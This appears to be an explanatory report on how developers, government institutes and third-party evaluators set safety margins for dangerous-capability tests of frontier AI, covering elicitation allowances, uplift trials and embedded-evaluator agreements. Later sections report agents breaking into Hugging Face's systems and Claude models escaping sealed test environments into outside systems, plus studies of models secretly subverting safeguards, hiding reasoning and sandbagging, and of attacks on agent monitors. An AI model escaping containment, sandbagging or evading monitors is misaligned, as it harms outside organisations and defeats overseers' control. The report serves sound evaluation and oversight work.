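In large part, the study strengthened the measurement by replacing a guess about what attackers could gain from fine-tuning with a test of what OpenAI's researchers could gain. Whether it also included a safety margin depends on the adversary. A novice or small group could not match OpenAI's training methods, and Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. OpenAI's extra effort therefore provided a margin against these adversaries. A state with its own AI researchers might match or exceed that effort, leaving no margin.

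The researchers listed several ways such an adversary might do better than they did. Their training data were limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous biology content out of the model's original training data, and an attacker could put it back. OpenAI described the hacking results as probable lower bounds.

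Outside reviewers had pressed for more effort on this point. METR, SecureBio and another expert, Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One recommendation it declined was to use a better scaffold in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain, a judgement that the remaining elicitation gap was small.

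The fine-tuned model was generally at or below o3's level, and o3 was below the High threshold, but neither document states by how much. The margin seems to have been large in cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered o3 well below the threshold. It may have been smaller in biology, where OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

The comparison with other open models doesn't provide a margin either, because it measures how much danger the release would add, not how close the model is to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High.

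The researchers also added no explicit margin to the fine-tuned scores to cover methods developed after the release. They tested the methods available in 2025.

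## Adding an assumed gain to the measured result

If evaluators want a result like the one from OpenAI's fine-tuning study to hold as methods improve, they have to add a gain that nobody has measured.

The term "assumed uplift" can refer to a gain in the model's own score that is expected from later prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. It can also refer to a guess at human uplift, or how much the model would help a person, when nobody has run a trial.

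A gain in score can be used directly as the allowance in the rule that score plus allowance must stay below the threshold. Human uplift comes in at an earlier step, because many thresholds describe what a person could do with the model. For instance, OpenAI's High level in biology depends on how much a model helps novices. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the baseline is the tools available in 2021. An evaluator who has only the model's score on a virology test must assume how much better a novice would do with that model.

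Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing human uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it.

If 2% of novices would complete a dangerous procedure unaided and the evaluators assume that U is 3, they expect 6% to complete it with the model. If no novice could complete it unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give such a model the highest level of scrutiny.

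Neither assumption can replace the other. An evaluator might add 8 points to a virology score to allow for next year's scaffolds, but a model that gains those points may still not help a novice who is stuck on a manual skill, such as keeping cells alive.

### Months of future progress

Some evaluators express the assumed gain as the equivalent of a period of progress, for example six months, the unit Anthropic once used to schedule its reassessments. Months are easy to understand and to fit to a release calendar. But a month of progress doesn't equal a fixed number of points or hours, so the allowance also depends on an assumed rate of progress.

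Time horizons make that speed visible. If horizons double every d months, a horizon of H hours grows in t months to

H × 2^(t/d).

Published estimates of d vary a good deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. UK AISI and Anthropic gave estimates of about four months in May and June 2026. (METR lowered some recent measurements by up to 20% in March 2026, so 89 days may be a little too fast.)

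Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 3 hours, the threshold is 8 hours, and the evaluators allow for six months of progress.

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon after six months | Below 8 hours? | Time to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 5.4 hours | Yes | 9.9 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8.5 hours | No | 5.7 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 12.4 hours | No | 4.1 months |

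Every row uses the same model, threshold and six-month margin, but the verdict changes at a doubling time of about 4.2 months. An evaluator who reports only "a six-month margin" therefore leaves out the doubling time, which decides the result. The calculation also multiplies any measurement error. If the true horizon could be anywhere from 2 to 4.5 hours, a four-month doubling time gives a range of 5.7 to 12.7 hours.

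These trends overstate what elicitation alone would add, because they follow the best models available at each date. Much of the growth comes from new models, and a model that is already on the market doesn't gain from the training of its successor. If elicitation accounts for a share s of the doublings, the formula becomes

H × 2^(s × t/d).

Better elicitation could take the 3-hour model to 8 hours within six months only if s were at least 94% at a four-month doubling time, or 69% at an 89-day doubling time. METR's comparisons of scaffolds found little or no gain, which tentatively suggests a much smaller share. So if the evaluators only need to cover better elicitation of this one model, the model probably stays below the threshold in all three rows.

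The full trend is the better allowance if the developer will keep training the model or will release a successor before testing again. Evaluators who state the allowance in months should therefore say whose progress it covers and how fast they expect that progress to be.

### An alert line below the threshold

Evaluators can lower the threshold by the expected gain instead of adding the gain to the score. The arithmetic is equivalent, but the developer has to choose the alert level before it sees the score. With an 8-hour threshold and six months between assessments, evaluators would set the alert at 4.4 hours if they expected horizons to double every seven months, at 2.8 hours if every four months, and at 1.9 hours if every 89 days. A 3-hour model sets off the last two alerts, the same two cases in which it failed before.

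Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this approach. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It sets an "alert threshold" below each level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment, and calls the gap between the two a "safety buffer". The framework specifies no general size for the buffer, and an alert threshold may draw on expert assessments as well as test results.

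The time the buffer must cover isn't fixed either. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release. It assesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. To decide this, it looks at general benchmarks and may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. A weak test at this stage could therefore unintentionally lengthen the time between full assessments.

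When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually includes safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the response may instead be to update the alert threshold. The company can also adjust the threshold if progress is using up the buffer too quickly.

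Moving the threshold after a model reaches it can be reasonable, for example if the test proves much easier than the dangerous task, but it gives up part of the advantage of choosing the threshold in advance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April 2026 update overall but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

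Google DeepMind includes a buffer to keep its evaluations conservative, because other people may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than the company puts into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it may also judge a model by how much the model speeds up its own work. Using its own effort as the benchmark is convincing only as long as no rival is better at using the model.

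The same update added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks at a lower level of ability and have their own proportionate safeguards. Several other developers also use tiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that tiers can trigger action well before a risk becomes intolerable. A lower tier gives useful warning only if models then take long enough to reach the higher one.

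### Treating a model as over the line

A developer can also skip the estimate and apply the stronger safeguards because it can't show that the model is below the threshold.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it expected later models to come close, so it began preparing stronger safeguards before it knew it would need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then used them because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and because some outside red-teamers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

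Anthropic had determined only that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, not that Opus 4 was over the threshold. The safeguards included stronger protection of the model's weights and filters that block answers useful for making biological weapons. The company was still evaluating the model and said it might return to the weaker standard. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under that weaker standard, without the added safeguards.

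A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached the capability level differs from one that the developer treats as if it had. Users see little difference because the safeguards are the same, but a developer that applies them as a precaution does so provisionally, without claiming anything about what the model can do.

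OpenAI has used similar wording. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which the system card described as a precaution. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a High model on OpenAI's scale removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model can reach the next level, Critical, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

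On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level. The August caution therefore looks reasonable in hindsight, though one case can't show how often such caution is right. The first precautionary High rating in cybersecurity had come only about seven months earlier, so the lower tier gave less warning than a developer might want.

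A statement like this gives only a lower bound on the allowance behind it. In the invented example, a model solves 42 tasks and the threshold is 60. If the evaluators can't rule out that the model is over the threshold, they must think a gain of at least 18 points is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether they have 18 or 50 in mind. Anthropic narrowed this range slightly when it also determined that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of safeguards. Its allowance was enough to reach one threshold but not the one above, although the two thresholds describe different adversaries and don't share a scale.

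Precaution is easier when the safeguards already exist, as they did for Opus 4. If they don't, a developer that can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold may have to stop work, and will be under much more pressure to conclude that it can rule this out.

### What a laboratory trial found

Evaluators often have no trial that measures human uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that developers who quantify these risks often rely on expert estimates because there is little historical data. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes is one of the few large experiments, and it provides some evidence of how reliable such estimates are.

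Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without instruction in a real laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions available over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

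The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%. These estimates were far too high for both groups in the trial, but the predicted ratio of the two rates, a little over 2, was less clearly wrong. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

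The AI group did better on some partial measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced novices' chances or more than doubled them.

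Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that evaluators should decide in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, then test whether they can exclude it, instead of reporting "no significant difference". Their example is a fivefold uplift. The interval lies well below 5, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models don't reach that standard. It doesn't exclude a doubling, because the interval includes 2. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without defining it, so an evaluator could use either standard and claim to be following the policy.

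### What the interval implies for newer models

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate or for models with better scaffolds and tools. Using 2.62 as a ceiling for a model released a year later would be a mistake. An evaluator can still use the trial as a starting point, and its details suggest where newer models might help more.

Participants had trouble assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. A more accurate model, or one connected to specialised biology software, could remove that obstacle. Other obstacles may be harder to remove by improving the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. Better training for users might also have raised the result, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded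 a picture for the model to examine. However, people who uploaded more pictures didn't do noticeably better at cell culture.

The same ratio can't apply to every task. Since 55.3% of people grew cells successfully without AI, the uplift on that task can't exceed 1.8. On the three-task sequence, where the unaided rate was 6.6%, it could in principle reach 15.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials, but there is little data to fit. Their review lists ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's tests on reconstructing a virus. The larger increase, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, was a factor of about 1.4. If a new model improved on the trial's models by the same factor, the cautious figure would rise from 2.6 to about 3.6. But the review gives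 no sample size for those tests, and one increase between two models is very little evidence about the size of the next.

An improvement on computer-based tasks may also fail to carry over to the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models improved substantially and beat experts on several benchmarks. Their models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory participants could also use. An evaluator who had assumed the same uplift in the laboratory would have greatly overestimated the laboratory result.

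*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pre-release evaluation at Amazon. The researchers fixed their criteria in advance and had experts grade non-experts' attack plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, but they confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological one. Uplift may still exist in the other three, but expert-level answers alone are a weak basis for assuming that a novice would do much better with the model.

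For a newer model, an evaluator could reasonably start from 1.4 as a middle estimate and something above 2.6 as a cautious one. The increase should be larger for tasks where the model's mistakes held people back. To claim that the uplift is still below 2, an evaluator would need a new trial, because the old one couldn't establish that even for the models it tested.

### The case for assuming nothing

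A sceptic could object that evaluators can get any answer they like by changing assumptions like these. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four reversed the verdict on the 3-hour model. The sceptic could add that cautious people will always choose the more alarming figure, as the forecasters in the laboratory trial seem to have done, and that false alarms have downsides. Anthropic accepts, for example, that its filters will inevitably block some legitimate requests.

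Assumed gains are partly arbitrary, but so is leaving out the allowance. An evaluator who adds nothing is forecasting that nobody will get more out of the model and that the developer won't improve it before the next test, which is often a poor forecast. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 100% on memory flaws entirely through better use of the same model. Zero may be a fair assumption for a claim that covers only a few weeks, if the weights are secure and a thorough test has stopped producing gains, but the evaluator still has to argue for it.

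Assumed gains can also be too small. Anyone who relied on the seven-month trend after 2024 would have allowed for too little progress. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, but found it was much easier.

Evaluators may still have good reason to lean towards caution. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would cost L, that unnecessary safeguards would cost C, and that p is the probability that the model is over the threshold. Treating it as over the threshold has the lower expected cost when

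p > C / (C + L).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 5%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. A developer could therefore be right to add safeguards to a model that is very probably safe, even though most such precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

This reasoning needs at least a rough probability, and the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't give one. Nobody can rule out a chance of one in a million, so a developer that took the phrase literally would have to treat every model as dangerous. In practice it must ignore doubt below some level, and that level is as much an assumption as a doubling time.

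Evaluators can limit the effect of a poor assumption by trying several. A model with a 30-minute horizon would reach only about 2 hours after six months even at the fastest of the three rates, so the choice of rate wouldn't change the verdict. The choice does change the verdict for the 3-hour model, and the evaluators should report this instead of picking one rate and announcing a pass.

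## How government institutes and third-party evaluators justify their allowances

Developers set most of the allowances described so far, usually for models they hope to release. Governments and independent organisations also test models or write rules for testing them. The European Commission needs duties it can enforce, the British and American institutes mainly inform their governments, and METR and other invited evaluators depend on developers for access. These differences affect which adversary each body considers, how much access and time it gets, what it claims afterwards and whether it states a margin.

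### The European duty to leave a margin

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way to comply. Independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

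Developers must comply with the Act, though they can choose another way to do so. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, with requests for information, access to models and recalls.

The main rule on margins is Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers must leave a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes account of under-elicitation, among other things. The measure contains no figure or formula, so two developers with the same score could choose margins of 5 and 20 points and both call them appropriate. Each would have to justify its margin to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

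Under the measure, developers must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could make these justifications more exact because developers can check how far their earlier results fell short. Suppose a developer's last four assessments turned out to be 3, 5, 6 and 14 points too low after users had spent six months with the models. A margin equal to the average shortfall, 7 points, would have been too small in one of the four cases.

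Whether the evaluator uses the average or the largest shortfall would change the verdict in the invented example, where the model scored 42, the threshold was 60 and the developer's own work might add 6 points. Adding the average shortfall brings the total to 55, so the model passes, but adding the largest brings it to 62, which is over the threshold. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but using them is better than guessing.

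Appendix 3.2 of the code requires developers' elicitation to match what the relevant misuse actors could do and how the developers expect customers to use the model. A developer therefore can't test a bare model and then sell it inside a capable coding agent. The elicitation methods must be at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. This standard rises as techniques improve, whereas a fixed margin in points could become outdated.

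Appendix 3.4, on testing resources, gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Developers must also provide enough staff and engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score, which are among the failures METR calls spurious. Testers also need adequate access, including to a helpful-only model if one exists.

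A developer could follow the 20-day example and still fall short of the duty to match misuse actors. The code's hypothetical attacker is a team of ten working for six months. Twenty business days is about a month, so a testing team would need roughly 60 people to do the same amount of work, though good testers may work faster than attackers.

Between full assessments, developers can run lighter tests that don't have to meet these standards for elicitation, time or staff. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if a new model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The developer shows this partly with lightweight benchmarks and must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in the comparison.

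Otherwise, developers must bring in independent evaluators. If they search but can't find qualified ones, they may continue, but they have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In practice this should mean a larger margin, though the code leaves the size of the increase to the developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published methods with Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These details describe Anthropic's effort, but they aren't enough to tell whether that effort matched a particular attacker's.

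### The UK institute's protocol

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot approve or block a release. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute intended its evaluations to be early warnings, with developers keeping the final decision. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also gives a scientific reason for this limited role. The institute thought the field was too young to certify a system as safe, and it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to the most that a well-motivated actor could get from a model.

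The AI Security Institute later spent two months standardising its elicitation experiments, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the resulting checklist. Researchers start with a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against leaks between the tasks used for elicitation and those used for the final score. The checklist includes fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers then report what failed as well as what worked.

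The institute records negative results so that its teams don't repeat each other's work, but these records could also help set an allowance. If a team tries 15 new ideas in a row and none raises the score, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 18% of similar ideas would work. That calculation assumes the ideas are independent, and it doesn't cover kinds of ideas the team hasn't thought of.

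A checklist can show that an experiment was well run, but not how far the result is from the model's limit. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts of the checklist as norms that are still developing.

The institute also has no single reference adversary. Its researchers consider how malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For an inexperienced actor, the institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and AI systems. Prompts written by experts could overstate what a novice would achieve.

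Suppose a model solves 18 of 100 intrusion tasks with a novice's prompts, 42 with a good public scaffold, and 51 when a well-funded team runs many copies together. If the threshold concerns novices, 18 is the right score today. But once someone packages the scaffold in a simple program, novices may reach 42. The 24-point difference is a measured basis for an allowance, provided novices can use the program without an expert to interpret the results. The institute thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast future abilities, but it describes this as an area of ongoing interest and doesn't offer a method for setting margins.

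### Light tests first, then longer ones

*Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing that the institute was still piloting. The light tier consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If these suggest a relevant increase in a dangerous ability, testers move to a standard tier, with elicitation tailored to the model and some work by experts. This takes another one to two weeks. The elevated tier can include full expert red-teaming and human uplift trials, and can take several weeks.

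This saves time, but some dangerous models may never reach the fuller tests. Suppose the light tests flag 70% of dangerous models, and the fuller tests detect 95% of those that reach them. Together they find about 67%, so about a third of dangerous models get through. The institute says that automated tests give low confidence about a model's best performance, and it lists their possible false negatives as an open question. A larger allowance after the light tests would send more models on to the fuller tests, but would also take more of the experts' time.

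Expert red-teaming is expensive, so the institute says it usually tests each scenario only once. By the method used earlier for 60 attempts, one failed attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. But an expert may try many approaches in a single session, which makes a failed session more informative than a single failed automated run. The institute can also draw on unusual expertise. The Star describes its staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some from the intelligence agencies.

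The institute has sometimes said which way its results are likely to be wrong. In a later comparison of open-weight models with the frontier, it said its set-up probably slightly underestimated the open models' maximum ability because it hadn't tailored its elicitation to them. If it measured the closed models more fully, the true gap was smaller than it appeared. However, "slightly" could mean 2 points or 8, and that difference would matter near a threshold.

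### Comparisons by the American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, which it can download and test without the developers' permission. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, covered general and cyber capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks, and the security of agents built on the model. CAISI compared the model's general capability with that of leading American and Chinese models, which is different from testing whether a specified attacker could use it to cause harm.

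CAISI's jailbreak tests also measured only resistance to prompts. CAISI cautioned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. An evaluator who wants to show that such a model is safe to release therefore has to rely mostly on measurements of its capabilities, so underestimating those capabilities is more serious.

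CAISI states its statistical uncertainty more precisely than most evaluators. Its preliminary results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, include 95% confidence intervals on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 4) would have about a 71% chance (odds of 10 to 4) if its score were 400 points higher. CAISI reported a wider interval for Kimi K3's cyber score than for other models' scores because it tested Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity.

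These intervals cover uncertainty in the estimate, but not what a better scaffold might add. METR's own scaffolds raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38%, a gain that would be worth about 62 points on CAISI's scale if every task were equally hard. CAISI could report such a figure beside the interval as a separate allowance. A single wider interval would hide how much of it came from judgement.

CAISI has also found successes that overstate a model's hacking ability because the agent looked up the solution online. Some of its test agents had internet access, so CAISI read transcripts to check for this. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, but none for the other models it checked.

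International guidance is less complete where evaluators rely most on judgement. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming and expert assessment of capabilities. It also excludes tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. For scaffold design and other questions about agents, it refers evaluators to other guides, including METR's example protocol. The document does not give institutes a common standard for estimating how much ability their testers missed.

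### What METR can claim

In its early work, METR had no government mandate and little control over its access to models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that people shouldn't think of METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and describes the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations carried out under confidentiality agreements. METR later said that its tests could not establish robust capability bounds. At that point, it could report that it hadn't found a dangerous ability, but it couldn't rule one out.

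METR has since made stronger claims, such as its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based that judgement largely on evidence from outside its test, so it didn't depend on how thoroughly METR had elicited the model. This kind of argument weakens as models approach the threshold.

METR also relies more on information from inside the companies. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received an unredacted copy and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on evidence including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public report. This kind of access lets a reviewer ask why a developer stopped testing or dismissed a failure, instead of inferring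 the reason from the score.

But this evidence comes from the developer. METR acknowledged after the 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. An outside test gives partial protection if the developer doesn't know the tasks in advance, but a document review may miss a test that the developer chose not to mention.

Confidentiality can also prevent readers from judging a review for themselves. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions, which included details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

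METR says it doesn't take payment for this work, although developers have supplied access and tokens. In its list of updates, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Funding can pay for more staff and better tests, but METR still depends on developers for time with unreleased models.

Most of METR's recent projects have lasted weeks. In one, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a four-week window and assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release doesn't manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. An allowance that starts on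 the release date would miss that earlier period.

### Specialist evaluators

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped test gpt-oss, contributes biological expertise that a general evaluator may lack. Its comparison of gpt-oss with o3 was evidence of the two models' relative ability, so OpenAI still had to decide whether gpt-oss's score was far enough below OpenAI's threshold.

In its later work for Anthropic, SecureBio reviews the company's reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio published a pilot review of one risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next. SecureBio had the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which is for narrow investigations and requires evaluators to get the company's approval to publish.

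Apollo Research looks for a different problem, a model that secretly works against its developers. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed to examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that someone could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence for the second claim would be failed attempts to provoke subversion, so its strength would depend on how hard the testers tried. The fourth claim is broader because it concerns reasoning that testers may never have seen.

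Apollo can report its findings on each claim, but it won't estimate how many points a model is below a weapons or cyber threshold. Its work could still affect the allowance. If Apollo found that models could hide their reasoning, evaluators would be less confident that a low capability score wasn't due to sandbagging.

All these evaluators must also judge whether their results apply outside the test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond a test's specific settings. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel adds that systems of several agents introduce many more sources of variation than a single model. A specialist's long experience with laboratories or hacking can help with this problem, but evaluators still need an allowance.

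### How the 2026 incidents affected cyber testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had entered outside organisations' real systems. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research and then began to examine Anthropic's.

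Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations from 23 July and later resumed them. As described earlier, the UK institute paused its own highest-risk cyber tests for a similar reason. These pauses protected outsiders from further harm but left less independent evidence about cyber abilities. A developer deciding on a release during such a pause should allow for more error, because no outside team has had the chance to find what its own testers missed.

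Evaluators also have to decide whether to give the model internet access. A real attacker can use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and contact other machines. Blocking access may make the score understate what that attacker could achieve, but allowing it may let the model find the answers to the test or attack someone else's system. A closed network with copies of common websites and tools is a compromise, though it can't contain everything an attacker might find online.

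Evaluators could measure part of this isolation's effect on scores by running a set of harmless tasks with internet access and then repeating them on the closed network. If the model solved 44% of them with access and 36% without it, the evaluators would have a reason to add about 8 percentage points to its score on an isolated test of similar but more dangerous tasks. They would first need to check whether the extra successes came from useful research or from answers posted online. The figure might also be too low for an attack that depends on communication with many machines.

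Giving outsiders deeper access also creates security risks. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. It believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information. A developer might reasonably cite such incidents when limiting access to unreleased models, but it could also use security as an excuse to hide unfavourable results.

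### What came of the embedded-evaluator pledges

Outside evaluators have little time before a release, which is one reason to place them inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Later that month, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

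Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. Reuters reported that by 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

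This access could help METR judge an elicitation allowance. Its staff might learn which scaffolds Anthropic tried, how much time the testers spent and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. The ban on architectural information might matter more for a numeric margin, since an outsider could use details of a model's design to check an estimate of effective compute. On 5 November, METR published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's August risk report, so some of its work concerns a dangerous capability.

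Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The European code similarly requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it still has a reason to protect the relationship.

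OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to examine the claims about subversion.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
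- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Apollo's project amounts to about 24 person-months, far more than a typical pre-release test. But none of the four agreements calls for an evaluator to estimate how close a model is to a biological or cyber threshold. METR can run elicitation experiments, but only to find misaligned behaviour in the selected run. OpenAI says these first assessments complement its own safety cases, and it has discussed further work with METR and Transluce.

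Thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access, because they are short pilots in which the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some employees. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI says that it developed the terms with input from the evaluators to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that standards for embedded assessments don't exist yet.

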